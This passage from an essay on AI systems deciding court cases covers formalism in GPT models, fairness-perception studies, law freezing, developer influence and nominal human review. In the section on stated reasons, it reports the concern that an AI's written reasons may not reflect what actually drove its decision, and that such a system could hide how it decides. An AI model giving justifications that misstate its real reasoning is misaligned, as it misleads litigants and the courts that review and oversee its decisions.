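Even late consent may not be fully free. If the machine can decide tomorrow but a judge is only available in eighteen months, someone who needs the money for rent will choose the machine. A company that has watched the system decide thousands of claims also knows much better than its opponent what it is agreeing to. A court could reduce both problems by keeping the wait for a judge short and publishing how often each type of party wins.

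### When following the law gives a bad result

GPT-5 chose the expected law in every run of the car accident case, while federal judges did so about half the time. Posner and Saran aren't sure that this makes it the better judge. *Formalists* believe that judges should decide cases only by applying legal rules to the facts. *Legal realists* reply that judges also respond to morality, policy and consequences, and many realists think they should. *The automaton-judge* attributes the appeal of AI judges to nostalgia for formalism.

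Some of the judges who chose Nebraska law may have wanted to avoid Kansas's cap on damages, which would have denied the injured passenger most of her compensation. In 2019, after the experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap for violating the right to a jury trial. On this view, the judges who avoided the cap rejected it before the court did, while a perfectly obedient machine would have kept applying it.

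But the Kansas court removed the cap openly, with reasons, for everyone. A judge who quietly picks another state's law helps one plaintiff, and the next may not get the same help. Judges also don't always depart from the law out of mercy. New York law required bail judges to consider only the risk of flight, but many also considered the seriousness of the charge and public safety. Posner and Saran suggest that such departures can prevent absurd results and maintain public confidence, but the departures can also keep people in jail for reasons that the legislature had excluded.

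Posner and Saran's main evidence that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the humans is that it decided the war crimes case much as law students did, and few people would want students as judges. This evidence seems weak. Students would make poor judges for many reasons, such as never having run a trial, and an answer to one legal question isn't wrong just because students would give it too.

It may be hard to make a model less formalist. Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o *The Case of the Speluncean Explorers*, a 1949 thought experiment by the legal philosopher Lon Fuller in which five fictional judges disagree about trapped cavers who killed and ate a companion. GPT-4o predicted that two of the five would overturn the remorseful commander's conviction. But when the researchers told it to decide the commander's case itself using each judge's philosophy, it upheld the conviction every time. When it decided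 as a realist, it used policy arguments only to defend the existing rule.

Posner and Saran suspect that models learn the "official story" of judging, in which judges simply apply the law, because that is what most legal texts describe. They tested only one old model on one case, but newer models have so far been more rule-bound.

One reply is that lawmakers can write the flexibility into the law. They often use standards, such as "reasonable care", instead of fixed rules. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* cites early evidence that chatbots reflect some of the concepts people use to make legal decisions. Germany's payment order procedure already excuses debtors who miss a deadline through no fault of their own.

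No set of exceptions covers every case. Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* uses the word "conscience" for the capacity to see that a mechanically correct result is unacceptable. It accepts that conscience rarely matters, but warns that a case that seems routine can turn out to need it. A court would therefore need a way to get such cases to a person, and it can't rely only on the system that missed the problem to decide which cases to refer.

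### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A losing party can contest a decision only if the court explains it. In *The AI Judge*, De Oliveira (2026) argues that giving reasons is also part of what makes a court's power legitimate. On this view, a court may bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification specific to their case and can defend it. A statistical system, however accurate, supplies correlations rather than a justification of this kind.

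In an April 2026 lecture, Posner said of AI systems that "it's not clear that the reasons are the motivations for their actual decisions", according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

Worrying about whether a decision is justified is different from worrying about what caused it. If the system refuses the $3,000 claim and cites the last payment date on page 41, anyone can check the page. The date justifies the refusal regardless of what happened inside the model. De Oliveira's contrast between correlations and reasons seems too sharp for a case like this.

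The cause of a decision matters more when the law leaves room for judgment. If a prestigious name determined the outcome, the written reasons probably wouldn't mention it, so an appeal court wouldn't be reviewing what decided the case.

Human judges have the same problem. In the war crimes experiment, they favoured the remorseful defendant without mentioning sympathy in their reasons. McCormack adds that trial courts very often give no written opinion. A machine has one advantage, because a court can rerun a file through it with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a judge.

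No person answers for a machine's reasons. A judge who rejects an excuse in March may have to explain in June why a similar one succeeded, but a model can defend either result equally fluently. Posner and Saran also warn that an AI that perfectly imitated human judges would decide as a realist but justify its decisions as a formalist. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting a machine built to hide how it decides.

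Discussing cases that could go either way, Posner told his audience, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

### Being heard by a machine

Fuller thought adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the parties take part by presenting evidence and arguments. On this view, a machine that can't respond to reasons isn't adjudicating. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) tested whether ordinary people share this view.

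Participants read a story about John Smith, who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drug charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided the case, whether John got a hearing, and whether the reasoning was easy to follow. A second experiment used only the bail story. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

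| | Three stories, 2020 | Bail only, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,710 | 5,086 |
| Effect of an algorithm instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| Effect of a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| Effect of reasoning that is easy to follow | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the bail experiment, a hearing and clear reasoning together roughly cancelled the fairness penalty for using an algorithm. People would therefore rate an algorithm that offers both about as fair as a human who offers neither. This comparison matters for courts that now decide cases on paper in a few minutes. But if the human court also offered both, most of the gap in perceived fairness would return.

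The gap seemed to come more from doubts about the algorithm's accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that John had no voice. Chen and colleagues therefore suggest that proof of accuracy might close it. But the stories had already described the algorithm as highly accurate, so publishing test results might help less than they hope. The participants were also reading about somebody else's case, more than a year before ChatGPT made talking to a machine common. In a newer experiment by Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, people still rated AI judges as less fair.

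McCormack thinks AI could make people feel *more* heard, because it can restate each side's case and keep correcting the summary until that side is satisfied. The American Arbitration Association's *MAICON 2025 Highlights* (2025) promotes this process as a way to make losing parties more willing to accept the outcome. The Nation (2026) argues that a machine can't reproduce the feeling of being heard because it only computes.

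McCormack may well be right about people feeling heard, since chatbots are good at listening patiently. But a system can give people that feeling while their arguments have no effect on the result. A court could check this by removing a party's best argument from each of a set of test files and seeing how often the outcome changes.

Another objection is that only someone who could be in the defendant's position should judge the defendant. This objection doesn't depend on feelings or accuracy, and no experiment could settle it. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) dismisses the theory as "quaint". The objection seems more persuasive for prison than for a $3,000 debt. According to Lat, the law professor Frank Pasquale similarly argues that an AI can't appreciate the gravity of sentencing someone.

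### Freezing the law

Courts change the law as well as apply it, and a system trained on past rulings may be poor at changing it. Buckland imagines that judges had been biased against asylum seekers from Chad. A system trained on their rulings would learn the bias, apply it to new cases, and then learn from its own decisions. He also asks which rulings the system should learn from. English law still uses *Mouse's Case* of 1608, about a passenger who threw another man's goods off a barge in a storm, and a training set of recent cases might leave it out.

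A system retrained on a court's past decisions could learn almost entirely from its own output. Suppose a court automated 30,000 debt requests a year, and judges decided only the 6 percent in which defendants objected. After ten years, judges would have decided 18,000 cases and the system 282,000.

A court can avoid this by training only on human rulings, but those would soon be few and unusual. Human appeal judges could still change the rules, and a new instruction could apply their ruling everywhere the next day, far faster than hundreds of separate judges would adopt it. McCormack accepts that people must settle new legal questions. But appeal judges need cases to work with, and they often learn that a rule is unclear or unjust when trial judges disagree about it. A single consistent system produces much less of that disagreement.

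### Who shapes every judgment

A system could pass every accuracy test and still favour one side. Suppose a single model decides 30,000 debt requests a year, and a slight bias towards creditors changes the result in 1 case in 100, always a close one. That would be 300 orders a year, and auditors might not count any of them as errors, because either result was defensible.

Developers influence these close calls whether or not they intend to. In one American appeal, a federal judge asked a chatbot whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Stanford's Daniel Ho warns against treating chatbots as "a lookup engine for American English", because developers train and tune them to produce certain kinds of output.

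Legislatures also shape every judgment, but they do it in public, and voters can replace them. A court could come closer to that by holding its own copy of the model and publishing the model's instructions. Outsiders could then see any later change, but not everything the original training had put into the model. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* predicts that AI will reduce discrimination and improve transparency, but says it is unclear how judicial independence could survive a shift of power to advanced AI.

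McCormack's interviewer, Nilay Patel, objected that judges have reputations and are eventually replaced by people with different biases. McCormack called this "a completely fair point" but replied that not every dispute needs a public court. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would tolerate a judge they couldn't influence through appointments. Such influence has drawbacks too, as the effect of elections on bail decisions showed, but people can at least see who holds it.

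### What a judge's signature changes

A court might hope to answer all these objections by having a judge sign each order, and the signature does make people more comfortable. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 people in which adding a human reviewer with the final say eliminated the fairness gap, even when the reviewer did very little. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals.

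*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes an American study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judging more than the majority did. People who expect human judges to treat them unfairly may find a human reviewer less reassuring, though neither study establishes this.

The 2026 experiments measured how fair a procedure looks. Most of the objections concern what the machine does, which a signature alone does not change.

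| Objection | AI draft that a judge signs (stage 3) | Order that no judge sees first (stages 4 and 5) |
|---|---|---|
| The system follows a rule to a bad result | Applies unless the judge works through the case | Applies, though an objection can bring in a judge at stage 4 |
| The reasons may not be the real ones | Applies | Applies |
| The law freezes | Applies, more slowly if judges rewrite drafts | Applies |
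| The developer influences every close case | Applies | Applies |
| No human takes responsibility for the judgment | Does not apply formally | Applies, until a judge hears an objection at stage 4 |
| Voters and officials cannot replace the judge | Does not apply formally | Applies, except to judges who hear objections |

Only the last two belong specifically to stages 4 and 5, and even these are only formally absent at stage 3. If a judge signs forty drafts in an hour, voters can still remove that judge, but the judge has hardly considered each defendant's case.

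The researchers call the danger "human-washing", meaning that nominal oversight makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. Policy Options notes that requiring human oversight limits the time and money AI might save, so courts would have a financial reason to keep that oversight nominal. If the public is as satisfied with a cursory review as with a careful one, public opinion won't push courts to pay for the careful one.
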